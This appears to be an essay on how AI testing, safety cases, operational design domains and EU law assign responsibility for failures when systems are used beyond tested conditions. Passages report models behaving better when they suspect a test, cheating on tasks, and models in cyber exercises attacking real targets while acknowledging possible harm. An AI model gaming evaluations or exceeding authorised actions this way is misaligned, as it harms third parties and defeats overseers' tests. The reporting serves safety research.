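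OpenAI concluded that a test should reflect the distribution and length of real tasks. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. It then restored limited access. But the company knew what to put in those tests only because the model had already failed in use. It had started with a small group of its own staff, which limited who would be exposed to the failures it hadn't foreseen.

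### Tests that are unrepresentative on purpose

A random sample of ordinary use will probably miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service handling a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses prompts designed to provoke failures.

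Kaur calculates how much such prompts can establish. By the rule of three, about 300 clean results are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and seven of the eight public test sets in Kaur's audit are at least that large. But a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass a set of 520 prompts 95% of the time, and it would pass the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, 81% of the time. Larger test sets help little with still rarer harms. If a developer wanted to know whether the rate was 1 in 100,000 or half that, a clean result on 100,000 prompts would lower the odds of the higher rate by only about 40%.

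Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a team whose campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. Readers therefore can't interpret a failed attack if the developer reports only how often attacks succeed. To estimate the 90%, the team would have to attack a model it already knows is dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a result. A campaign counts as one trial no matter how many prompts it contains, because the attackers adapt each prompt to the previous replies.

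None of this shows how often harm occurs in use, because finding a failure shows only that it can happen, not how many users will encounter it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily and then correcting for the bias, but the correction requires estimating the density ratio. That would be especially hard for deliberate attacks, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of real ones. The two best-known sets of harmful prompts differ from each other about as much as they differ from ordinary use, so neither is an obvious substitute for real attacks.

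### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Even this measurement depends on which examples represent real use. Transcripts with replies written by one Claude model looked the most real to every judge, and the mix of such transcripts could change the models' ranking.

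In OpenAI's deployment study, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore largely avoids the problem of the model recognising tests, but ordinary conversations seldom contain the situations that safety testers most want to examine.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But in a newer experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only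 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

If a model behaves differently when it classifies a task as a test, its classification creates a boundary between test and use. Suppose it cheats on 7% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 34% of the rest. If it classifies all of a developer's tasks as tests, the developer will measure a cheating rate of 7%. If it classifies only 5% of real tasks as tests, it will cheat on about 33% of real tasks. Neither the developer nor the deployer chose this boundary, and they might not find it by comparing the tasks' topics, languages or lengths.

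In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya raise a similar concern about monitoring. A model that behaves well mainly because it expects to be watched may behave badly when it doesn't expect to be. They studied a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 that came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment test samples in which the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

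This can leave testers unable to support a claim at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was in a test. Developers' own reports may not settle how far to trust the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In its audit, Anthropic judged that awareness of testing had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that the report gives little idea of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the results for the model's awareness of testing.

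### Tests that turned out to be real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The incidents therefore count as tests if judged by the instructions, but as real use if judged by their effects.

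In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers restarted the model from points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic suggests that training may be partly responsible, since many training tasks are simulations.

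Anthropic had not found the problem in its tests before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved by permitted means. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had stated that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. This time the claim was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. It considers representative tests of alignment an open research problem.

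A separate incident occurred in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later resumed one of these runs in a simulation, after adding to the model's progress notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still continued the attack in every sample. Developers who test a model's judgment with direct questions may therefore learn little about how it will act during a long task.

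Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trusted. They advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, since some models also do this in real use. A developer who accepts that advice can't dismiss a failure as out of distribution just because the model thought it was being tested.

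## Safety cases and certificates, and who writes their limits

Engineers in transport and other dangerous industries can't wait for records of use to show whether a product is safe, because it could kill someone in its first week. They therefore write down its limits in advance and make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument depends heavily on who describes that environment.

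### Operational design domains

That description is usually called the *operational design domain*, or ODD, a term from automated driving. It is defined in SAE J3016, the standard that sets out levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes that definition, which covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day as well as features of the road and traffic.

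The manufacturer writes the ODD and assigns the level of automation, which under J3016 reflects the designers' intent, not measured performance. A Level 4 system drives without a human ready to take over, but only inside its ODD. A shuttle that can drive only in one business park on dry days may therefore have the same level as a driverless taxi that covers a whole city.

Two later standards give manufacturers a common vocabulary. BSI PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution published in 2020, sorts conditions into scenery (such as junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, uses a similar scheme. A manufacturer that follows them should state how much rain its system can handle, but the standards don't set the amount.

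UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the ODD and what happens when the product leaves it. It sets no pass mark for performance on the road. The company proposes both the limits and the evidence, and an independent assessor checks the argument. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for machine-learning components, also starts from a description of the operating environment and derives requirements for the data. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues write in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) that developers using AMLAS are expected to consider whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to justify and document any discrepancies.

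An ODD normally lists conditions and doesn't specify a reference distribution. It can allow heavy rain without specifying what share of journeys take place in it. In the earlier example of routine and hard inputs, a mix with 1% hard inputs and one with 20% could both fall entirely within the same ODD, though the second breaks the developer's promise.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) writes a safety claim as a contract in which the output must meet certain guarantees whenever the input meets certain assumptions. Nobody can check this for every input, so the practical aim is to keep failures to a small share of the inputs that meet the assumptions, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Burton concedes that nobody can perfectly characterise those weights for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Any measured failure rate is therefore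 an approximation, even if everyone agrees on the operational design domain (ODD).

### From an aviation limit to a sign detector

In aviation, engineers can derive a neural network's permitted error rate from an authority's figure, but they add assumptions about use along the way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Civil aviation guidance allows a failure with minor consequences once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide such allowances among the parts of a system, and here the sign detector may fail on 4 flights in 10,000. They assume that an average flight passes two of these signs, so the detector may miss 2 signs in 10,000.

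The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. If it misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 in 100,000, well within the limit.

But successive frames of a video are nearly alike, and Pai accepts that they aren't independent. In the worst case, the detector would miss the same 10% of signs in every frame, perhaps because their paint had faded. It would then miss 10% of signs overall, 500 times the limit. Pai assumes independence only to set the requirement and wants developers to verify the detector on realistic sequences.

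The failure rate per flight also depends on the figure of two signs per flight. At an airport where aircraft pass ten signs, a detector that exactly met its limit would fail on about 20 flights in 10,000, five times the allowed rate, even if every image were inside the ODD.

Europe's rules for such components are unfinished. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards those requirements.

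In a paper for a regional meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". The word "declared" suggests that the applicant drafts the limits, although the agency can refuse to accept them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how a whole system operates into an operational design domain (ODD) for its machine-learning part. An international group that includes regulators has been writing an industry standard on machine learning, but had not published it when Pai wrote in 2025.

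### Inside the ODD but new to the model

An input can meet every written condition and still be unlike anything the model has learned. Pai calls inputs *in-ODD* if they are consistent with the defined input space, and *in-distribution* if they are consistent with the function developers had in mind during training.

Suppose the sign detector's ODD allows only daylight and dry weather, and its training images show only clean signs, some of them at night. A faded sign on a dry afternoon is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, so the guarantee covers it even though the detector may well miss it. A clean sign under floodlights at night is in the training distribution but outside the ODD. The detector would probably find that sign, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

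Hodge and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure inside an ODD. The developer may have collected too few examples, as with the rare European road sign mentioned earlier, or the model may not have learned from adequate examples. The second can happen, for instance, when the developer chooses the training settings with the best overall score and those settings do poorly on one sign. The first problem needs more images, and the second needs different training. A driver can't tell which one caused a failure, and both count against the guarantee.

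An easier remedy is to revise the model's requirements or shrink the ODD, which Hodge and colleagues report that safety engineers do when they find that data cover part of the ODD poorly. The developer of the runway detector could exclude faded signs from the ODD. That may be reasonable if the developer tells pilots and the airport keeps its signs painted. But the detector is no better, and the people who run the airport and the aircraft now have to deal with faded signs.

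Ryan and McDermid think the problem goes deeper, because people describe an operational design domain in terms of roads and weather, while a neural network works with arrays of numbers. In their example, an image-recognition program labels street art on a building as a bus. Fog and rain make driving harder for people but not necessarily for a program, which may have difficulties no human would think to list. Ryan and McDermid fear that relying too heavily on the written domain will create false confidence. They propose probing a model to find out where it actually works, though they don't yet know how feasible that is.

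Such probing could reveal faults that a human checklist would miss. But it would make a poor limit for a guarantee because, as with any boundary that depends on performance, the developer could place each new failure outside it.

### Limits drawn from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development. They can often give sensible ranges for single conditions, such as altitude, but struggle with combinations, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the ODD from recorded conditions.

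Their method places a smooth hill over each recorded point, with a height of 1 at the point itself and close to 0 far away. For a new situation, it combines the heights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on into a single score:

affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)

If two hills have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 for a situation, and the rest are negligible, the situation's affinity is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The situation is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold.

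People still shape the result of this automatic calculation. They label some records as outside the ODD, and the method narrows the hills until those records fall below the threshold. They also set a "false-exclusion budget", the share of acceptable conditions that the ODD may wrongly leave out. Raising that budget from 1% to 5% tightens the boundary, so more acceptable flights fall outside it.

The result isn't a reference distribution either, because Christensen and colleagues merge near-identical records and ignore how many there were when they draw the boundary. A condition that occurred on 1,000 flights counts the same as one that occurred once. And because records show only what people have already done, an ODD built from a fleet's past journeys could leave out safe conditions that nobody met and include ones that were reckless to operate in, unless someone labelled those as outside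 the ODD.

### How much misuse outweighs testing

People will sometimes use a system outside its ODD, and Kläs and colleagues include those uses in the safety case. Let *f* be the failure rate within scope and *s* the share of uses that fall outside it. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assume the worst, that every such use fails. Then

total failure rate ≤ *f* × (1 − *s*) + *s*

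Suppose tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 within scope, and 1 use in 1,000 falls outside it. If every use outside the scope is counted as a failure, the overall failure rate is at most 0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.001, or about 1 in 990.

| Failure rate in scope | Share of uses out of scope | Bound on total failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 999 |
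| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,961 |

Making the system ten times as reliable within its scope hardly changes the bound, while halving misuse almost halves it. A developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to support the figure of 1 in 100,000, by the rule of three. The figure of 1 in 1,000, which affects the bound far more, may come from a few experts' judgment.

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the share of uses outside the scope from past usage data and specialists' experience, and they think statistics alone will usually not be enough. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany and should miss no more than 0.2% of them without a warning. Some cars will cross into France, and Germany may redesign its signs. From records of where cars have been and how often signs change, the researchers suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside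 the scope, which leaves about 0.15% for failures within it.

They treat the share as growing over time. If it reached 0.2%, even a flawless detector could not meet the target, and the guarantee would lapse even though the software and its test results had not changed.

The manufacturer will often hold the fleet data and employ the experts, so the party that gains most from a low estimate may also supply it. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be suitably pessimistic. A deployer may know more about its own case. For example, a car-hire firm in Kehl, across the Rhine from Strasbourg, could tell the manufacturer that its customers drive into France every day.

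The 100% failure rate for France is an upper bound. The detector would probably recognise most French stop signs, since they look much like German ones. But the manufacturer has promised nothing about France, so anyone who wants to use a lower figure there has to justify it.

A developer can advertise a lower failure rate by narrowing the ODD, but the same formula then gives the deployer a weaker bound on total failures. Take the earlier system with 1% hard inputs, which fails 0.06% of the time if the ODD covers both easy and hard inputs. If the developer excludes hard inputs but users keep sending them, the failure rate inside the ODD falls to 0.01%, while the bound on the total rises from 0.06% to 1.01%. Users still see failures 0.06% of the time.

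### Monitors that watch the boundary

A runtime monitor can detect when the system leaves its scope, which reduces the share of uses that are out of scope and uncaught. If half of the out-of-scope uses in the stop-sign example occur abroad, and a simple GPS check catches 99% of those, the uncaught share falls from 0.05% to about 0.025%. Kläs and colleagues are willing to include this reduction in the calculation because developers can estimate how often cars go abroad and how reliably GPS detects it.

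Kläs and colleagues are much more doubtful about detectors that learn to spot unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable targets for such detectors, such as a given false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Kläs and colleagues agree that developers can measure false alarms, since they have plenty of inputs from within the scope. But nobody has a representative sample of everything outside it, so a detection rate applies only to the out-of-scope inputs that developers tested. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the numerical argument.

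That seems the safer view, given how much the ranking of detectors changed between image collections in the experiments described earlier. Christensen and colleagues add that a learned detector would itself need an ODD.

The system also needs a way to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Kläs and colleagues mention slowing down, switching to a simpler method with a better safety record, or asking the driver to take over. The last option puts the driver in charge just when conditions have become unusual. Instead of using a monitor, a manufacturer can state the ODD only in the manual and rely on drivers to observe it. Investigators questioned this practice after crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

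### A certificate with a public threshold

Levy and Perl's plan would take some of these choices away from the developer by having an authority set and publish the maximum failure rate and the range of inputs. The developer would get a certificate only if a statistical test put the upper bound on the system's failure rate within that limit.

The test starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the test uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. It repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. The test needs no access to the model's inner workings, so an outside body could run it.

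Levy and Perl claim that a certificate would move accountability to the developer from operators and users who can't assess what they oversee. This is plausible within the certified range, because the limit is public and a failed retest would show that the developer's figure was wrong. The developer could no longer meet its obligations by pointing to a human supervisor or a warning in the terms of use.

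Responsibility may shift to the deployer when a system is used outside the range its certificate covers. Levy and Perl accept that the certified rate no longer holds if conditions of use change materially, so a deployer could find it hard to complain about a failure under the new conditions. They also suggest that courts might treat the certified rate as a benchmark, as with accepted risks in aviation and medicines. That could help a developer defend itself after an accident, if such accidents were no more common than the certificate allowed.

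The developer would also keep some influence over the boundary. Levy and Perl want regulators and developers to work out the range of inputs together. If the confidence scores don't fit a bell curve, one of their two remedies is to narrow the range until the scores do fit, and flag the excluded inputs as uncertified. With language models, scores often don't fit when the test replaces single characters to imitate typing errors, but usually do when it substitutes words with similar meanings. A developer could then certify the model for synonyms even though its users make typing errors.

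Testing with small alterations is also limited. Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system and consider glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. These alterations don't cover larger differences, such as a pedestrian wearing an unusual costume instead of a coat. And because the test starts only from photographs that the model already classifies correctly, a model that missed 5% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still get an excellent score.

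The braking example is an illustration with no test results, and its limit of one failure per billion hours would be very hard to certify. Levy and Perl calculate the number of samples with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples for a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 73 years. The test also gives a failure rate per altered image, while the limit is per hour, so someone has to estimate how often a car encounters each kind of glare or scratch.

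In one comparison that Levy and Perl cite, the method's estimates for a language model were within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures of about 94%. That is impressive for a robustness score, but the error is more than a million times the braking system's limit. For now, the proposal is most convincing where society would tolerate a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Even there, the authority would have to make sure that the altered inputs resemble what users send.

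### Limits for general-purpose models

A car's designers know it will drive on roads, but a language model's developer may have little idea how customers will use it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes the safety of a general-purpose model impossible to assess as a whole, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular design rather than a generic vehicle.

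Khlaaf proposes giving AI systems ODDs of their own. Each would describe a use by its area of application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, the assets at stake, and characteristics such as age or disability that might put some people at greater risk. If a model serves many areas, someone would have to assess each intended use separately.

The developer need not be the one who writes the ODD. Khlaaf also has in mind organisations that use a model they didn't build. A hospital could write an ODD for a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and it would probably describe the patients better than a distant software company could. But the hospital would also have to test and defend those limits, often without knowing what data the model was trained on.

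Khlaaf's categories are a useful start for finding hazards, but they don't include frequencies, and Khlaaf leaves estimating how likely each harm is to later research. The categories can also be too coarse to separate cases that matter. In the earlier experiment, the medical chatbots did much better with the complete cases that doctors wrote than with the patchy messages that members of the public sent. An ODD for adults in Britain asking about symptoms in English would have included both kinds of input.

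Researchers have also sketched safety cases for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Some of these avoid the question of distribution by arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain disaster, whatever anyone asks it to do. This argument works only if testers have found the best ways to draw out that ability, and it fails once models become capable enough to cause the disaster.

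In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) consider a model with dangerous abilities, a research agent inside an AI company that could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a judge decides who is right. The safety case depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its surroundings can tolerate some errors.

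Distribution shift threatens the claim that the agent will stay honest, because next year's research won't resemble this year's. Buhl and colleagues propose that the company keep training the agent on the work the agent actually does, so that the training distribution follows the distribution in use. The company then has to keep up with a boundary that moves as the work changes, rather than fix one in advance.

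The training will always lag a little behind new kinds of project. Suppose one makes the agent dishonest in 5% of its answers, and the company needs 1,000 answers to correct this. Up to 50 dishonest answers could get through. The company can survive 50 misleading experiments, but perhaps not one answer that persuades it to switch off its security. The argument therefore depends on someone's judgment that a few errors could not be disastrous in this setting. Buhl and colleagues present their case as a sketch and list open research problems.

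In the sketch, one company both develops and deploys the agent, so it can see and respond to the shift. A customer who ran a fixed copy of the agent would not get the continued training and could not rely on that part of the argument.

### What the deployer takes on

Suppose the X-ray program's ODD covers only adults and two makes of scanner. The hospital gets a figure it can rely on for those films, if its mix is similar to the one tested. It also has to identify all other films, keep them out of the program and find another way to read them. If 30% of its films fall outside the ODD, radiologists will have to read those without the program's help. If busy staff run them through the program anyway, the hospital will probably have to answer for the errors, depending on the duties the law places on each party.

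With a broad ODD, such as any chest film, the hospital has fewer inputs to screen out, and more of the failures count against the developer. The developer may respond by promising less. For the system with routine and hard inputs, the developer could safely promise a failure rate of at most 5% under any mix of the two, but that would be little use to a hospital that sends 1% hard inputs and would see a rate of 0.06%.

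If the developer instead quotes the tested average for the whole ODD, the earlier dispute with the specialist clinic recurs. All the clinic's films are inside the ODD, but the average doesn't fit its mix of cases.

Deployers can protect themselves by asking for more than an overall error rate. Burton's examples of possible guarantees include limits on how unevenly errors fall across kinds of input and on how many can occur in a row. If the developer disclosed the separate error rates of 0.01% for routine inputs and 5% for hard ones, the clinic could count the hard films in last month's records and calculate its own rate of 1.0% before signing the contract.

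## What laws say about who sets the limits of use

A hospital or employer can negotiate limits with a developer only if it has some bargaining power and knows what to ask for. Legislators have therefore written default rules. The most detailed rules for AI are in the EU's AI Act, which lets the developer, or "provider", describe what its system is for and then attaches duties to that description. US law on medical devices and British law on self-driving cars also start from the manufacturer's description, but the US law leaves more to doctors and the British law leaves more to the government.

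### The provider's own words

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Whether a system is high-risk, and what its provider must then do, depends largely on its intended purpose. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that could still result from predictable human behaviour. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a major revision in July 2026 left both definitions unchanged.

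A provider can therefore limit its system's intended purpose in writing, but the rest of its materials must be consistent with that limit. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the intended purpose. A ban in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promoted the banned use. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the final version was expected by the end of the year. Even then, the guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

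Providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to meet these duties because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for listed uses, including recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

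### A hiring tool that crosses a border

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applicants for shop jobs in Germany. The company trained and tested it on German applications, and the instructions limit its use to Germany. A retailer buys the program for its German shops, then uses it for its Polish shops too. In German schools 1 is the best grade and 6 the worst, while in Polish schools it is the other way round. Even if the applications are translated perfectly, the program may put the Polish applicants with the worst grades at the top of the list.

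Under Article 10, the provider's data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the geographical setting, but only as far as that purpose requires, so German data are enough for a tool intended for Germany. If the company had advertised the program for the whole EU, it would have needed data that covered Polish schools. The provider's description thus determines which population the data must represent, but not how closely, because Article 10 gives no measure of "sufficiently representative", a phrase that has many meanings in both law and statistics. The provider must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure, including the assumption here that a low number means a good pupil.

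Article 9 requires tests against "probabilistic" thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose, but it gives no figures. The provider must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, which probably includes use in Poland if the provider knew that the retailer had shops there. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider might meet this duty with a clear warning about grades, or with software that rejects Polish addresses. It doesn't have to make the program work in Poland or publish a failure rate for Polish applicants. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse therefore doesn't require the provider to promise good results in those situations.

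The provider then puts the limits in the instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, the circumstances that could change it, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. The provider has to describe the test data, the expected inputs and the results for particular groups only "when appropriate". Good instructions would explain that the program is designed for German grades, but they might still omit the mix of applicants used to measure its accuracy. Even a German retailer would need that information to work out the error rate for its own applicants.

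The retailer also has duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, so it may not use the program in Poland. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, as written down by the provider. It must monitor the program and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that even proper use may create a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the program.

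Under Article 25, someone who changes a system may take on the provider's duties. One way this happens is when a company turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, for example by building a recruitment tool out of a general chatbot. The German program is already high-risk, so this case doesn't apply to the retailer. But the retailer would become the provider if it put its own name on the program or made a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

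Taking an unaltered program across a border may not count as changing it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a similar case, in which a retailer starts using its hiring tool for every job it advertises, not just entry-level ones, without changing the software. Schnurr finds the law ambiguous when a tool's purpose expands but stays within one use the law lists. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, published the report in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

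| What the retailer does | Its likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Uses the program unchanged in Poland | Deployer, in breach of the instructions |
| Retrains the program on Polish applications to suit it to Poland | Probably the new provider |
| Puts its own name on the program | New provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| Builds a hiring tool from a general chatbot | New provider |

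The first two rows imply that a retailer that retrains the program to try to fix the problem will probably have to carry out a new conformity assessment, while one that leaves the grades reversed remains a deployer. The second retailer has broken the law but has no duty to test the program on Polish applicants, who are worse off as a result.

When a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The seller of a hiring tool could hardly use this exemption, because its system was high-risk from the start.

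Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how much the first assessment covers. If the company assesses its program for both Germany and Poland, it pays for the Polish tests and the retailer can expand freely. If it assesses the program only for Germany, anyone who adapts it for Poland will probably have to pay for a new assessment.

### Systems with no fixed purpose

This scheme works best when a system has a specific purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model may advertise it for nearly any task involving text, so few uses fall outside the intended purpose unless the developer excludes them.

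*How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, published by CEE Legal Matters, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft bans the use of its assistant Copilot to filter job applications. If someone at a customer company then used Copilot to screen CVs, that could count as changing its intended purpose, and the customer would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to assess a model that it didn't build and can't inspect. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without realising it.

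Schnurr describes a harder case, in which staff still rank the applicants themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience. If this use changed the assistant's purpose, many ordinary customers would be providers of high-risk systems. The test for substantial modification is little help, because it compares a system with the one the provider originally assessed, and a general assistant has usually had no such assessment.

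The Commission's draft guidelines would put the duty back on a developer whose advertisements showed its assistant sorting job applicants. If the developer consistently and genuinely excluded recruitment, the duty would be more likely to fall on the customer.

Under separate Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This is a poor measure of how much the model's use has changed, though it may be a reasonable measure of how much the model itself has. An employer can turn a chatbot into a CV filter with a page of instructions and no training. That employer would not be a model provider under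 these guidelines but could still be the provider of a high-risk system.

In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's page on its enforcement powers. Signatories agree that their safety tests will have *external validity*, meaning that the results reasonably represent the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests that developers can show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real use. For example, a developer might report that its tests lasted an hour while customers' agents work for days.

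The Code doesn't require a reference distribution or a failure rate. Because people know so little about how these models will be used, a frank account of the differences may be more useful than a precise figure for an invented mix of tasks. But the developer sends its full report to the Commission's AI Office, while a deployer may see only a summary. The deployer then has to judge, with less information than the regulator, whether the difference between an hour and several days matters for its own work.

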